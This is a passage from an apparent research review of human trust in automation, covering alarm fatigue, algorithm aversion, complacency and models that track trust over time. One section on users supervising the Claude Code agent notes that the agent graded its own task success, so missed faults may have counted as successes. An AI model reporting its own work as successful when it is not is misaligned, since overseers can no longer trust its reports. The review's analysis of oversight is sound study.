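With the values used in most of their simulations, users who trust after three safe rounds lose a little under half as many points to checking, over ten rounds, as users who always check. When the penalty is small, a safe developer earns 3.5 points a round from anyone who adopts the system. An unsafe developer earns 3.9 from a user who never checks but only 0.39 from one who does, because that user leaves after the first of the ten rounds. From these payoffs, we calculate that making an unsafe system is more profitable only when more than about 89% of adopters never check, so a small minority of users who check can protect the rest.

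How users and developers behave over time depends on how burdensome checking is. In one set of simulations with the same small penalty, developers kept their systems safe when the burden was small. With a larger burden, safety came and went in cycles: users stopped checking a safe product, developers cut corners, and users became careful again. When the burden was larger still, most users first adopted the system without checking, developers then made it unsafe, and users finally abandoned it.

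A run of good outcomes may therefore happen partly because other people are checking. Each user who stops checking saves a little effort but makes the product slightly less safe for everyone. Bashir and colleagues conclude that lasting safety requires penalties larger than the extra cost of making a system safe, along with checking that users can manage at least occasionally.

The model is not fitted to data on real users or companies. In the model, each developer is also either safe or unsafe throughout its dealings with a user. This excludes the case in which a good record would be most misleading, where a developer behaves well until the user stops checking and then changes.

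### Experienced users of a coding agent

Claude Code is Anthropic's AI agent for writing and changing software. By default, it asks the user to approve each action, but users can turn on full automatic approval to let it act without asking. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among people with 750 sessions.

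Experienced users also interrupted the agent more, which doesn't fit with complacency. People with around 10 sessions interrupted it in 5% of turns, and more experienced users in about 9%. A turn lasts from when the agent starts work until it stops. Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise: beginners approve each step and so rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong.

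Users who turn on automatic approval may also give up less checking than it seems. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people who must approve many actions stop paying close attention to them. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) agrees that asking people to click "OK" every few steps will not keep them safe. People who click without reading are much like the students who looked without seeing. A user who stops approving each action and watches the agent's work instead may be checking more than before.

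But experienced users may interrupt more often without catching a larger share of the agent's mistakes. Anthropic acknowledges that they may take on harder tasks, which need more human input. Suppose the agent needs correcting in 8% of a beginner's turns and 20% of an expert's. The beginner, who interrupts 5% of turns, could then catch at most 63% of the problems, and the expert, who interrupts 9%, could catch at most 45%. Many interruptions also have causes other than mistakes. Users made about 32% of interruptions to supply corrections or missing technical context, and 17% because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

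The comparison may partly reflect who becomes an experienced user. It covers people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone with 750 sessions when the study came out in February had averaged about five a day. People who had bad experiences with the agent may have stopped using it long before reaching that many. Because manual approval is the default, some of the change may also come from people getting round to switching it off.

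Other figures in the study also fit either interpretation. Among Anthropic's staff, the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. Staff may have intervened less because the agent deserved more trust. But Claude itself judged whether the tasks had succeeded, so a task with faults that both it and the staff missed would have counted as a success.

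Among other agents built on Anthropic's models, people were involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones. Anthropic suggests that approving each step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows. Checking fewer actions may be a reasonable way to save effort, but it could leave the least supervision where faults are hardest to see. Claude Code partly makes up for this by stopping to ask questions more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, though this helps only when it detects its own uncertainty.

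Automatic approval would be misuse if the expected harm from the mistakes it lets through outweighed the effort of checking for them. This is unlikely for a small script that the user will test before relying on it. Approving each action beforehand could easily be worth the effort when an agent is changing a company's live customer database, because a later interruption might come too late. To tell these cases apart, researchers would need to know how often the agent makes mistakes that its users miss, how much harm those mistakes do and whether users review the work afterwards. Independent programmers could inspect a random sample of automatically approved work from new and experienced users who had set similar tasks.

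Even then, the answer might not apply to other kinds of work. Programmers can run code to see whether it works, but Anthropic notes that checking an agent's output may take much more effort in law, medicine or finance, and so the change from approving to watching may be slower there or take a different form.

### Handing the task back

One proposed remedy for complacency is to return the task to the operator for short periods. This is a form of adaptive automation, in which the division of work between person and machine changes during use. Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, in *Effects of Shifts in the Level of Automation on Operator Performance*, write that adaptive automation may keep the benefits of automation while reducing its drawbacks.

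In the first life-support experiment, students who had used an aid for three 40-minute blocks then had to work without it. They diagnosed faults as accurately as before and somewhat faster. But those whose aid had also carried out the repair steps became slightly worse at keeping the oxygen level in range, while the other students who had used an aid improved. The manual block came last, so the experiment can't show whether working manually would have made students check the aid more carefully afterwards.

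Whether manual work corrects an operator's trust probably depends on what the automation does. An operator who takes over watching for malfunctions will see how often they occur, but one who takes over a pump learns about their own skill and not about the controller. With the success rates used earlier, running one batch in 20 by hand would produce about one fewer good batch in every 200. The operator would still need to read the gauge during some of the automatic batches.

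Trainers could also let people experience a failure, as Manzey and colleagues suggest. Telling people about failures seems less effective. All the students had heard that the aid could be wrong, but a fifth of those who had not seen it make a mistake still followed the wrong diagnosis. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, similarly conclude that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. Practice with a real failure may work better, but the Royal Majesty case suggests it should include failures that set off no alarm. Such practice also has a drawback, since the early mistake kept students' trust in a mostly reliable aid lower for most of the session.

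## Disuse after failures and false alarms

A failure can make an operator check more carefully, but it can also make them stop using a system that would still have helped. Gao and Lee's model showed that an operator who loses trust in a pump controller and switches to manual control may not notice when a maintenance crew repairs it, and so may keep running the pump manually long after the fault is fixed.

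An operator can stop using an alarm without switching it off, by no longer checking when it sounds. The operator then doesn't find out which later alarms were real.

### Compliance and reliance

Suppose the dairy installs an alarm that sounds when the milk may be under-heated. The operator can depend on it in two ways. *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006), following earlier work by Meyer, calls these compliance and reliance. Compliance means acting when the alarm sounds. Reliance, in the narrower sense used in research on alarms, means getting on with other work while the alarm is silent.

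False alarms should mainly reduce compliance, because the operator learns that the alarm often sounds when nothing is wrong. Misses should mainly reduce reliance, because the operator can no longer take silence to mean that the milk is safe and has to keep checking the gauge.

Dixon and colleagues tested this with 32 students, who tracked a drifting target with a joystick while monitoring a gauge that was deliberately hard to read. In half of the 80 main trials, a fault moved the gauge out of its safe range, and students had to press a key as soon as they noticed. One group worked without an alarm, and another had an alarm that was always right. A third group's alarm sounded for all 40 faults, but also in 32 of the 40 trials without a fault. The fourth group's alarm gave no false alarms but missed 32 of the 40 faults. Students knew which kind of error to expect.

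The detection score in the table combines how many faults students caught with how often they reported faults that weren't there. A higher score is better.

| Alarm | Seconds to report a fault when the alarm sounded | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.91 (comparable faults) | 3.03 |
| Always right | 0.41 | 3.20 |
| Many false alarms | 1.69 | 2.04 |
| Many misses | 0.37 | 2.61 |

As expected, false alarms reduced compliance. Students who had experienced them took four times as long to report a real fault as students with the perfect alarm, probably because they checked the gauge first. Misses had no detectable effect on compliance, but students with the miss-prone alarm tracked the target less well because they were also watching the gauge.

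False alarms also reduced reliance. The third group's alarm never missed a fault, so students could safely have ignored the gauge while the alarm was silent. Yet they tracked the target worse than students with the perfect alarm, even in trials when the alarm never sounded. Dixon and colleagues suggest that false alarms are so noticeable that people come to see the whole system as unreliable. They also consider that students may have looked at the gauge early to prepare for an alarm. That would have made sense, since the alarm sounded in 72 of the 80 trials, although looking early didn't make the students any faster. False alarms might reduce reliance less when alarms are rare.

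Other research is more mixed on whether misses or false alarms are worse. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences* found that alerts prone to misses harmed performance, and that allowing four false alarms for every miss improved accuracy as well as performance on a second task. *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (2025) cites an experiment in which easy misses and easy false alarms had similar effects on trust. It also notes that a false alarm on a railway may cause only a delay.

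### Why a good detector gives mostly false alarms

The share of alarms that are true depends on how common the hazard is as well as on how good the alarm is. Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, give the formula:

*share of alarms that are true = hits ÷ (hits + false alarms)*

Suppose the dairy's alarm detects 99% of under-heated batches and sounds for only 2% of good ones. If one batch in 1,000 is under-heated, the results over 100,000 batches would be:

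| | Under-heated | Good | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm sounds | 99 | 1,998 | 2,097 |
| Alarm is silent | 1 | 97,902 | 97,903 |

Only 4.7% of the alarms are true, although a batch that doesn't set off the alarm is almost always good. For half of the alarms to be true, only about one good batch in 1,000 could set off the alarm. *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems* likewise argues that most collision warnings in cars will be false, even if the system is very sensitive, because collisions are so rare.

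An operator's first experience of the alarm could easily be worse than its average performance. About one alarm in 21 is real, so there is a 23% chance that the first 30 will all be false. An operator who then stops answering will not discover that rate.

Even so, this alarm is worth answering. With the costs used earlier ($200 for an under-heated batch that leaves the plant and $4 to read the gauge), checking is worthwhile whenever the chance of a fault is above 2%. Answering would save about $5 per alarm on average, so ignoring the alarm would be disuse. If only one batch in 5,000 were under-heated, about 1% of alarms would be true and the operator would be right to ignore them. A high proportion of false alarms doesn't by itself mean that people should stop answering.

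### Answering only some of the alarms

People usually answer some alarms and ignore others. Bliss (1993), in *The Cry-Wolf Phenomenon*, gave 138 students alarms that were true 25, 50 or 75% of the time while they worked on other tasks. About 90% of the students matched the share of alarms they answered to roughly the share they expected to be true, a habit known as probability matching. The other 10% or so answered either all of the alarms or none.

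Probability matching is a poor strategy when alarms all look alike, because if one is worth answering, they all are. An operator who answered 4.7% of the dairy's alarms would catch fewer than five in 100 under-heated batches. A less sensitive alarm could work better with such an operator. If engineers reset the alarm to detect only 90% of under-heated batches but sound for just 0.5% of good ones, about 15% of its alarms would be true. An operator who matched that rate would catch about 14 in 100 under-heated batches.

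The "cry wolf" effect, in which false alarms make people slow to answer later ones or stop answering them, depends heavily on whether people can check if an alarm is real. Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek ran four experiments with 256 people and alarms that were true between 10 and 90% of the time. When participants couldn't check and no more than half of the alarms were true, most left many unanswered. The effect was much smaller when they could check, even if checking took more effort, but extra work on other tasks affected this result.

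*A Process Model of Trust in Automation* (Zuniga, McCurry and Trafton, 2014) found no cry wolf effect. Its 60 students earned points by following a moving box on a screen, and an alarm sounded when another window might need attention. Students answered about 97% of alarms, whether the alarm gave false alerts on 3% or 15% of occasions. They lost three points for each second they looked at the other window, while a true alarm was worth 100. Most alarms in every group were also true, so students had little reason to stop answering.

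### Nurses and air traffic controllers

Hospital monitors are a more extreme case, because nearly all their alarms require no action. Bonafide, Lin and colleagues (2015), in *Association Between Exposure to Nonactionable Physiologic Monitor Alarms and Response Time*, filmed 36 nurses at a children's hospital for a total of 210 hours. Of the alarms about a patient's condition, 87% in intensive care and 99% on a general ward required no action. Many of these were still accurate, since 39% of such alarms on the ward correctly reported the child's condition.

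In one study, nurses responded more slowly to potentially critical alarms if the same patient's monitor had given many unnecessary alarms in the previous two hours. That looks like a cry-wolf effect, but the study was too small to adjust for workload, and nurses whose patients set off many alarms may simply have been busier.

Bonafide and colleagues then ran a larger study of 38 nurses and 100 patients that accounted for several such factors. Healio's *Nurse response time to alarms varies based on intuition* (2017) reports that only 50 of the study's 11,745 alarms required action. This time, unnecessary alarms in the previous two hours had no effect on response times.

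The larger study doesn't rule out a cry wolf effect that develops over years. A nurse who has heard tens of thousands of unnecessary alarms learns little from another 50 in one afternoon. Nurses with less than a year's experience responded in 4.4 minutes, compared with 8.8 minutes for more experienced nurses, which fits a gradual loss of compliance. But experienced nurses may also be better at judging which alarms can wait. Nurses responded to alarms for lethal heart rhythms in 1.2 minutes and to other alarms in 10.4 minutes, so they were not treating all alarms alike.

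Air traffic controllers showed no sign of the effect in Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*. The researchers examined radar records from around the time of 497 alerts at five facilities. The alerts warned of aircraft coming too close together, and 47% were false. Facilities with more false alerts did not have more late or missing responses to true ones. Controllers often acted before the alert sounded. They can see the aircraft on radar and judge the danger for themselves, which fits the finding that people ignore fewer alarms when they can check them.

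The comparison covered only five facilities, so it could have missed a modest effect. Some controllers also get many more false alerts. *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers' situation awareness* (2024) examined 315 conflict alerts in West African airspace over 11 months, and experts judged 313 of them false.

### Seeing an algorithm make mistakes

People can also reject advice by relying on their own judgment. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) asked 361 people to predict from application data how well MBA students had done compared with their classmates. A statistical model made predictions from the same data. Participants first saw the results of 15 of the model's predictions, 15 of their own, both or neither. They then chose whether their own predictions or the model's would determine their bonus.

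People who had seen the model's results were less likely to choose it, and the same thing happened in three further experiments, even though the model was more accurate than people in all of them. People's average error was at least 15% larger than the model's in predicting students' success, and at least 90% larger in ranking American states by number of airline passengers.

Most people who saw both sets of results saw the model do better, but even they chose it less often than people who had not seen its results. The difference was not significant in one of the four experiments.

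The confidence ratings suggest that people went wrong in how they judged their own predictions. In the first experiment, people who had seen no results rated their confidence at 3.0 out of 5 for the model and 2.7 for themselves. For those who had seen both sets of results, the ratings were 2.6 and 2.7. Losing some confidence in the model was not necessarily a mistake, since its predictions were off by 23 percentile points on average and people may have expected better. But their own predictions were off by 27 points, and their confidence in themselves hardly changed.

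Across the experiments, most people who were equally confident in the model and the human chose the human. Seeing the model's results also made people less likely to choose it over another participant, so pride in their own work can't be the whole explanation. But people were more willing to bet on the model against another participant than against themselves.

### The students who ignored a better aid

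*A Framework of Automation Use* (Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues, 2001) describes an earlier experiment by Moes, Knox, Pierce and Beck in which 67% of the college students who took part chose to ignore an automated aid, even after learning that it had made half as many errors as they had over 200 trials.

Dzindolet and colleagues showed students photographs of terrain for about three quarters of a second and asked them to decide whether a soldier was present. The students saw an automated detector's answer only after giving their own. At the end, they chose whether their own answers or the detector's would earn them cafeteria coupons on ten randomly selected trials. Among students who had learned that the detector was far better, 81% still chose their own answers.

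The choice was all-or-nothing, so students couldn't keep their own answers when they felt sure and use the detector's when they were guessing. In a similar experiment, students saw the detector's answer before giving their own. They were wrong in 27% of the trials where the detector was wrong, and in 13% of those where it was right. By the researchers' measure, these students were more prone to misuse than disuse. People may therefore refuse to hand a task to an aid and still follow its individual answers too readily.

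Some students also refused the aid for reasons that had little to do with trust. In one experiment, 17% of those with an automated aid said they felt morally obliged to rely on themselves, as did 44% of those whose aid was another person. One student wrote that being paid for their own performance seemed "more 'fair'".

### Limits on algorithm aversion

These results don't show that people generally dislike automated advice. Students in the research by Dzindolet and colleagues expected an automated aid to make about 14 errors in 200 trials and a human aid to make about 46. Participants in *Algorithm Aversion* who had not seen the model's results also had more confidence in the model than in the human forecasts. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) conclude in *Algorithm appreciation* that people prefer algorithmic to human judgment. People may start with a high opinion of automation and lower it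 when they see mistakes, which would reconcile these findings.

In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016), people were also more willing to use imperfect algorithms if they could modify them, even slightly. Some apparent distrust may therefore be reluctance to give up control completely.

Mistakes also don't necessarily end people's reliance on language models, which people rely on heavily at first. When Jones and colleagues compared AI and human advisers, an AI that had been wrong half the time still persuaded just over half of the participants in the last conversation, even though they had received feedback. The AI gave arguments for each answer, and participants could accept or reject each one separately. In the forecasting experiments, participants saw only numbers and had to commit to one forecaster.

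### When refusal is reasonable

In the experiment by Dixon and colleagues, students whose alarm gave many false alarms were slower and less accurate than students with no alarm. An operator would probably do better with that alarm switched off, so switching it off would not be disuse.

Ignoring one type of alert can also be a sensible way to save time for other alerts. *Connectedness, Cognitive Load, and Human-AI Oversight in Cyber Operations* (2026) cites a vendor's survey in which computer security teams received an average of 4,484 alerts a day and couldn't deal with 67% of them. It also describes analysts who "rationally learn to ignore" types of alert that harmless local activity sets off. Ignoring these alerts becomes dangerous if an attacker can set off the same type.

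Doctors' responses to electronic warnings are similarly hard to judge. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) examined about 1.6 million alerts sent to 112 primary care clinicians. Clinicians who had overridden a drug alert overrode 99.9% of its repeats for the same patient in the same year. These overrides may be reasonable rather than careless, because a clinician who has already considered a warning has little reason to change their mind if nothing about the patient has changed.

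Ancker and colleagues found that clinicians were about 30% less likely to accept a care reminder for each additional reminder they received per visit. But acceptance of newly introduced reminders did not generally decline over time, so familiarity alone doesn't seem to have been the main problem. The researchers could not tell which overrides were mistakes, and they note that many are appropriate.

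A fault that may return is another good reason for caution. Suppose the pump controller gets 95 batches in 100 right if the repair has worked and 60 if it hasn't, while the operator gets 85 right by hand. Automatic control is the better choice for the next batch only if the repair is more than 71% likely to have worked. An operator who puts that chance at 60% is right to keep working by hand if they are considering only the next batch.

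However, that operator would probably do better to test the controller. In ten trial batches, the operator would lose less than half a good batch on average. The trial would usually show whether the repair had worked, since a repaired controller would fail in about one batch in 20 and a faulty one in about eight. If the repair had worked, the operator would then gain about ten good batches in every 100 by using the controller. Permanently refusing to use a system is much easier to justify when one failure could kill someone and the system can't be tested safely.

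### What brings people back

An apology gives the operator no new results, so under the counting rule it should not affect trust. It might help if the operator takes it as a sign that someone has found the fault and is fixing it. We expect that benefit to disappear at the next failure, but none of the experiments described above tested apologies.

An explanation can do more if it lets people predict when the system will fail. If an engineer tells the pump operator that the controller fails only during surges, the operator can go back to using it in steady flow. This fits Lee and See's finding that people will rely on faulty automation when they know about the fault in advance. The explanation should keep helping as long as it is accurate, but a failure in steady flow would discredit it.

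Seeing a record of good performance also reduces disuse. Dzindolet and colleagues found that students were less likely to reject the soldier detector if they got feedback on its better performance after each trial, at the end of the 200 trials, or both. However, the 67% and 81% who rejected their aids had also received feedback at the end, so a single summary is often not enough. Students made their choice at the end of the task, so these experiments don't show whether the benefit lasts for weeks.

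People can also regain trust by watching the system work. The drivers whose car had swerved recovered their trust within minutes, and the students supervising the life-support system recovered theirs after about 20 correct diagnoses. Both groups kept seeing the system perform after it failed, but someone who has stopped using a system would first have to try it again.

A real emergency may have a similar effect on how people respond to alarms. In the larger hospital study, nurses responded in 5.5 minutes if a patient's earlier alarms had required intervention, and in 10.7 minutes if they had not. Patients who had needed intervention were probably sicker, so nurses had good reason to hurry whether or not they trusted the alarm more.

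Better alerts may not change the behaviour of people who have stopped reading them. A clinician interviewed for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* said of alerts, "you just click through them automatically". Some clinicians broke the habit only after their role changed or they made an error.

Hospitals can remove useless alerts, but a lower override rate afterwards doesn't necessarily mean that trust has recovered. Ancker and colleagues cite a hospital where pharmacists overrode 93% of alerts before the hospital removed irrelevant ones and 86% afterwards. Suppose pharmacists had accepted seven of every 100 alerts, and the hospital removed 50 that they always overrode. They would then accept seven of every 50, so the override rate would fall to 86% even if they paid no more attention to the remaining alerts. To find out whether trust had recovered, the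 hospital would need to compare responses to the alerts it kept before and after the change.

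## Does tracking trust over time predict misuse and disuse better?

A hospital that wanted early warning of alert fatigue could ask its pharmacists how much they trust the alerts. Asking once is cheap, but asking every month is a nuisance, so the extra answers have to be worth having. The argument for them has four steps:

1. Outcomes change trust.
2. Trust, together with context, changes reliance.
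3. Reliance changes which outcomes occur and which ones people see.
4. Two people with equal trust today may therefore be heading in different directions, and a single measurement of trust can't show this.

*A review of mathematical models of human trust in automation* similarly argues that trust is much less useful for explaining behaviour when researchers treat it as a fixed result, as many experiments do. But there is evidence against each of the four steps.

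### Rising and falling reliability

If the first two steps are right, trust should rise and fall as automation gets better or worse, and reliance should rise and fall with trust. *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation* (Holland, Perry and Neyedli, 2024) tested this online with 80 people, after excluding 59 others whose unaided answers were little better than guesses. Participants looked at blue and orange squares in a ratio of 51 to 49 and chose the more common colour. An automated aid then gave its own answer, and participants could keep theirs or change it.

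Each person did six blocks of 50 trials. For half the participants, the aid was right 50% of the time in the first block and improved by ten percentage points per block, to 100% in the last. The other half had the same blocks in reverse order. Participants were not told which answers were correct. Every ten trials, they rated their trust in the aid and their confidence in themselves. The researchers also recorded dependence, or how often participants switched to the aid's answer when it disagreed with theirs.

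Trust stayed level both in the group whose aid improved and in the group whose aid declined, with no significant difference between their trends (p = 0.74). Dependence rose by about two percentage points per block with the improving aid and fell by about three with the declining one. Neither trend in dependence was significant alone (p = 0.15 and p = 0.05), but the difference between them was (p < 0.001).

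Holland and colleagues conclude that dependence can change independently of trust. However, dependence changed far less than it should have. It differed by only 10 to 15 points between an aid that was right half the time and one that was always right. Participants had only two colours to choose from, so the first aid was no better than guessing, and they should never have switched to its answer, but they should always have switched to the perfect aid's answer.

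Even that change could have happened without anyone noticing that the aid had changed. People tend to be less sure of their wrong answers than of their right ones. Suppose someone is right 70% of the time unaided. When the aid disagrees, they switch 60% of the time if their first answer was wrong and 40% of the time if it was right. With the worst aid, only 30% of disagreements come from the person's own mistakes, so they switch 46% of the time overall. With the perfect aid, all disagreements come from the person's mistakes, so they switch 60% of the time. Dependence rises by 14 percentage points even though the person's opinion of the aid and way of deciding stay the same.

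Adding feedback did not make trust follow reliability, though the lack of feedback seems an obvious reason for the flat trust ratings. In *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence*, another 80 people went through the same six levels of reliability and learned the right answer after every trial. Those whose aid started out perfect trusted it more throughout than those whose aid started at 50%, even in the last block, when the first group's aid was useless and the second group's was perfect.

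Simple counting can't explain this result. By the end, both groups had seen the aid get 225 of 300 trials right, so people who counted would have reached about the same level of trust. First impressions may have lasted because reliability changed gradually, whereas the faults in the juice plant were abrupt.

People's final answers were more accurate when the aid was more reliable, which the researchers take as a sign of complacency. But accuracy would rise with the aid's reliability even if people's reliance never changed. For example, someone who is right 70% of the time on their own and sides with the aid in half of all disagreements would get 60% of final answers right with the least reliable aid and 85% with the perfect one.

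Trust ratings that stay level over time are, on their own, no more useful for predicting misuse than the first rating. But if the aid's accuracy has fallen over the same period, level ratings are a warning sign of misuse.

### Trusting people who don't use it

Other studies also find a gap between trust and behaviour. *The relationship of trust and dependence* (Patton and Wickens, 2024) reviewed earlier research and found a low average correlation across people between trust in automation and dependence on it. In experiments that varied reliability, increases in reliability raised trust ratings twice as much as they raised dependence.

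A low correlation between trust and use across people is partly a reason to follow each person over time. Suppose one programmer's trust in an AI assistant falls from 90 to 80 while their use of it falls from 50% of tasks to 40%. A colleague's trust falls from 60 to 50 while their use falls from 80% to 70%. Both before and after these drops, the more trusting programmer uses the assistant less, even though each person's trust and use fell together. People interpret rating scales differently and work under different rules, but these differences matter much less when researchers compare each person with their earlier self.

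However, neither an initial trust rating nor repeated ones predicted how much 17 US Army aviators used automation in *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks* (Ranes, Vogl and Atchley, 2025). The aviators handled four simulated flight tasks at once in four sessions of about five minutes each. They could switch on automation for any task themselves or when a prompt suggested it. They filled in a questionnaire about their general trust in automation beforehand and another about their trust in this automation after each session.

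The task and the workload did predict use. Aviators switched automation on unprompted on 59 of 68 occasions for managing resources and 51 for tracking a target, but only 25 for communications and 24 for monitoring systems. They were also more likely to accept a prompt when their workload was higher.

With so few participants, Ranes and colleagues could easily have missed a modest effect of trust. A single rating for the automation as a whole also can't explain why someone uses it for tracking but not for communications. And trust may affect how closely people watch automation more than whether they switch it on. In the fourth experiment of his doctoral thesis, Lee found that operators monitored automation more often when they didn't trust it.

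### More use and less trust

Surveys of AI users seem to contradict the second step. Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, surveys developers every year. Its *Developers remain willing but reluctant to use AI* (2025) reports that use of AI tools rose among its more than 49,000 respondents while trust in the tools' output fell. The Decoder's *Developers rely on AI tools more than ever but trust is slipping* reports that 84% used the tools or planned to, up from 76% a year earlier, while 33% trusted their accuracy, down from 43%. TechSpot puts trust in the same survey at 29%, down from 40%. The level of trust is therefore uncertain, but both accounts show a drop of about ten points.

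These figures don't show that the same developers lost trust and used AI more. Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026) notes that respondents choose to take part, and that the 2025 survey asked how often people used AI, while earlier surveys asked only whether they used it. Someone who used it once a month might have answered "no" to the old question but counted as a user under the new one.

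Use is also an imprecise measure of reliance. A developer who accepts a tool's code without reading it and one who tests every line both count as users. If developers who lost trust began testing more, their reliance fell even though their use did not. They may also have kept using the tools because their employers expected it or because checking the code was still quicker than writing it themselves.

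Use of AI is also growing among the general public. *Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026) found that 65% of American adults had used a language model in the past week, up from 52% in early 2025. Half of adults were not confident that most people would use AI appropriately, though that is a judgment about people, not about the accuracy of AI. Among users, 39% said they were becoming too dependent on language models for answers. Some people evidently rely on these models more than they think is wise, and a question about trust alone might not reveal this.

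Levels of trust and use can also differ widely at one point in time. USAFacts' *How many Americans are using AI* (2026), drawing on Census Bureau data from June 2025, reports that 35% of households used AI to find information and 14% of people trusted that information. The first figure describes households and the second individuals, so they are not directly comparable. People can also sensibly use a source they don't trust as a starting point.

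### Whether reliability would predict just as well

A company that knows how often its automation is right may not need to ask anyone about trust. Gao and Lee offer some support for this. Their model's main input was the timing and size of faults. It calculated trust from those faults, without ratings, and fitted operators' choices well.

Reliability predicted how many operators would use automatic control, but not which ones. Everyone in the same condition faced the same schedule of faults, so reliability can't explain why one operator gave up on the controller and another didn't. Reliability also didn't predict use among the Army aviators, who used automation about equally whether its reliability was 70% or 90%.

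People can respond to a system's reliability only to the extent that they can perceive it. Lee and See argue that trust guides reliance when automation is too complex to understand completely. This applies strongly to AI assistants, whose developers may not know how reliable the assistants are on a particular user's tasks.

The third step, that reliance changes what people see, also does not hold in some settings. In both experiments with coloured squares, the aid gave its answer on every trial, regardless of what participants had done before. When people see the same results whatever they choose, their opinions should usually converge. Small differences may last when people can see automation perform only while using it, but the evidence for this comes mostly from equations and simulations.

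### When earlier ratings help

The fourth step has a mathematical weakness. Under the smoothing rule with a single learning rate, tomorrow's trust depends only on today's trust and the next outcome. Two people with the same trust and learning rate who see the same outcome will therefore have the same trust tomorrow, even if their trust differed in the past. Under this rule, once today's rating is known, earlier ratings don't improve the prediction.

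Earlier trust ratings help with prediction if something besides current trust affects what happens next. In Gao and Lee's equations, trust moves halfway towards the operator's belief about the controller at each step when *s* is 0.5 and there is no random variation.

Suppose two operators both have trust of 0.60, but one step earlier the first operator's trust was 1.00 and the second's was 0.20. From each pair of ratings, we can infer a belief of 0.20 for the first operator and 1.00 for the second. If those beliefs don't change, the first operator's trust will fall to 0.40 at the next step and the second's will rise to 0.80. A researcher with only the latest rating would have made the same forecast for both.

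How far a trust rating falls after an error also depends on how much evidence the rating is based on. The day and night operators at the dairy both started with trust of 80%, but an error by the controller lowered the day operator's trust by one percentage point and the night operator's by seven. A researcher who had seen how they reacted to earlier errors could have predicted the difference.

But repeatedly asking people to rate their trust may change it. A driver asked to rate a car's automation eight times in 15 minutes may start to look for faults or repeat an earlier answer to seem consistent. Researchers could test for this by having some people rate their trust after every trial and others only at the end, then comparing the two groups' final trust and their reliance throughout. None of the experiments described so far made this comparison.

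Asking less often would reduce the risk, and may cost little accuracy, as it did for Guo and Yang's model of trust in drones.

### What the models have predicted

Some models of trust and reliance report impressive results, but they predict different things and face different tests.

| Model | What it predicts | What the researchers tested it on | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee | Use of three automatic controllers | Operators of a simulated pasteurisation plant | Explains 60.9 to 86.5% of the variance |
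| Gao and Lee | How many operators use automatic control, and for how much of a trial | The data that guided their choice of settings | Explains 74 to 79% of the variance |
| Fer and colleagues | Trust ratings | Ratings held back from a study of 53 people | Explains 64.9% of the variance, or about 70% with running totals of past results |
| Guo and Yang | Trust ratings | Each person in turn, using data from 38 others and some of that person's own ratings | Typical error of 0.072 on a scale from 0 to 1 |

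Lee's result is the most relevant to reliance because his model explains operators' behaviour in terms of their trust, their self-confidence and a personal bias for or against automation. In a further experiment, the same kind of model also described how operators behaved under different faults.

To forecast what a new operator will do, the model needs an estimate of that operator's personal bias, which a researcher would normally get from the operator's past behaviour. But Lee found that these biases corresponded to operators' general attitudes towards automation, so a questionnaire might provide a rough estimate for someone new.

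It is also unclear how much of the result depends on trust. The equation, as Williams and colleagues give it, includes the operator's previous use of automation, and people tend to repeat what they did last time. If use in one period correlates at 0.8 with use in the next, previous use alone explains 64% of the variance in later use. To show what trust ratings add, researchers would have to compare the full model with one that includes only past use and the faults.

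Fer and colleagues tested their model more strictly, on ratings it had not learned from. By our calculation from their figures, always guessing the average rating would give a typical error of about 1.2 points on their seven-point scale. The first version of the model reduced this to 0.72, and using running totals of some variables reduced it to 0.66. This is modest evidence that a record of past outcomes helps predict trust.

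However, the model predicted trust, not reliance. It used participants' identities, so it was probably also trained on other ratings by the same people, which would make their missing ratings easier to predict than the ratings of new people.

None of the models in the table predicts misuse or disuse. Even a correct forecast that an operator will leave the pump on automatic doesn't show whether doing so would be a mistake.

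### Two operators with the same rating

To predict misuse or disuse, a supervisor needs trust ratings taken over time, a measure of what the automation can do, and a record of when people relied on it.

Suppose half of all batches come in steady flow and half during surges. The controller gets 95% of batches right in steady flow but 45% during surges, or 70% overall. Two operators each get 80% right by hand in either condition. The best policy is therefore automatic control in steady flow and manual control during surges.

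| Week | First operator's trust | Batches on automatic | Second operator's trust | Batches on automatic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 90% | 50 | 10% |
| 2 | 85 | 80% | 55 | 20% |
| 3 | 80 | 70% | 60 | 30% |
| 4 | 75 | 60% | 65 | 40% |
| 5 | 70 | 50% | 70 | 50% |

In week 5, both operators' trust matches the controller's overall success rate, and both use the controller for half of their batches. If those are the steady batches, neither operator is doing anything wrong, and a supervisor who began keeping records that week would see no difference between the two operators.

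If the trends continue for another week, the first operator will run ten steady batches in every 100 by hand. This disuse will result in about 1.5 fewer good batches. The second operator will leave ten surge batches in every 100 on automatic, and this misuse will result in about 3.5 fewer. The operators therefore need opposite warnings, and the second operator's is more urgent.

Both operators' trust keeps changing by five points a week, which suggests that it will go past the correct level of 70. If they were simply learning how good the controller is, their trust would level off at 70, and under the smoothing rule it would change by less each week as it got closer. The first operator may be giving failures too much weight, and the second may be missing some of the controller's faults.

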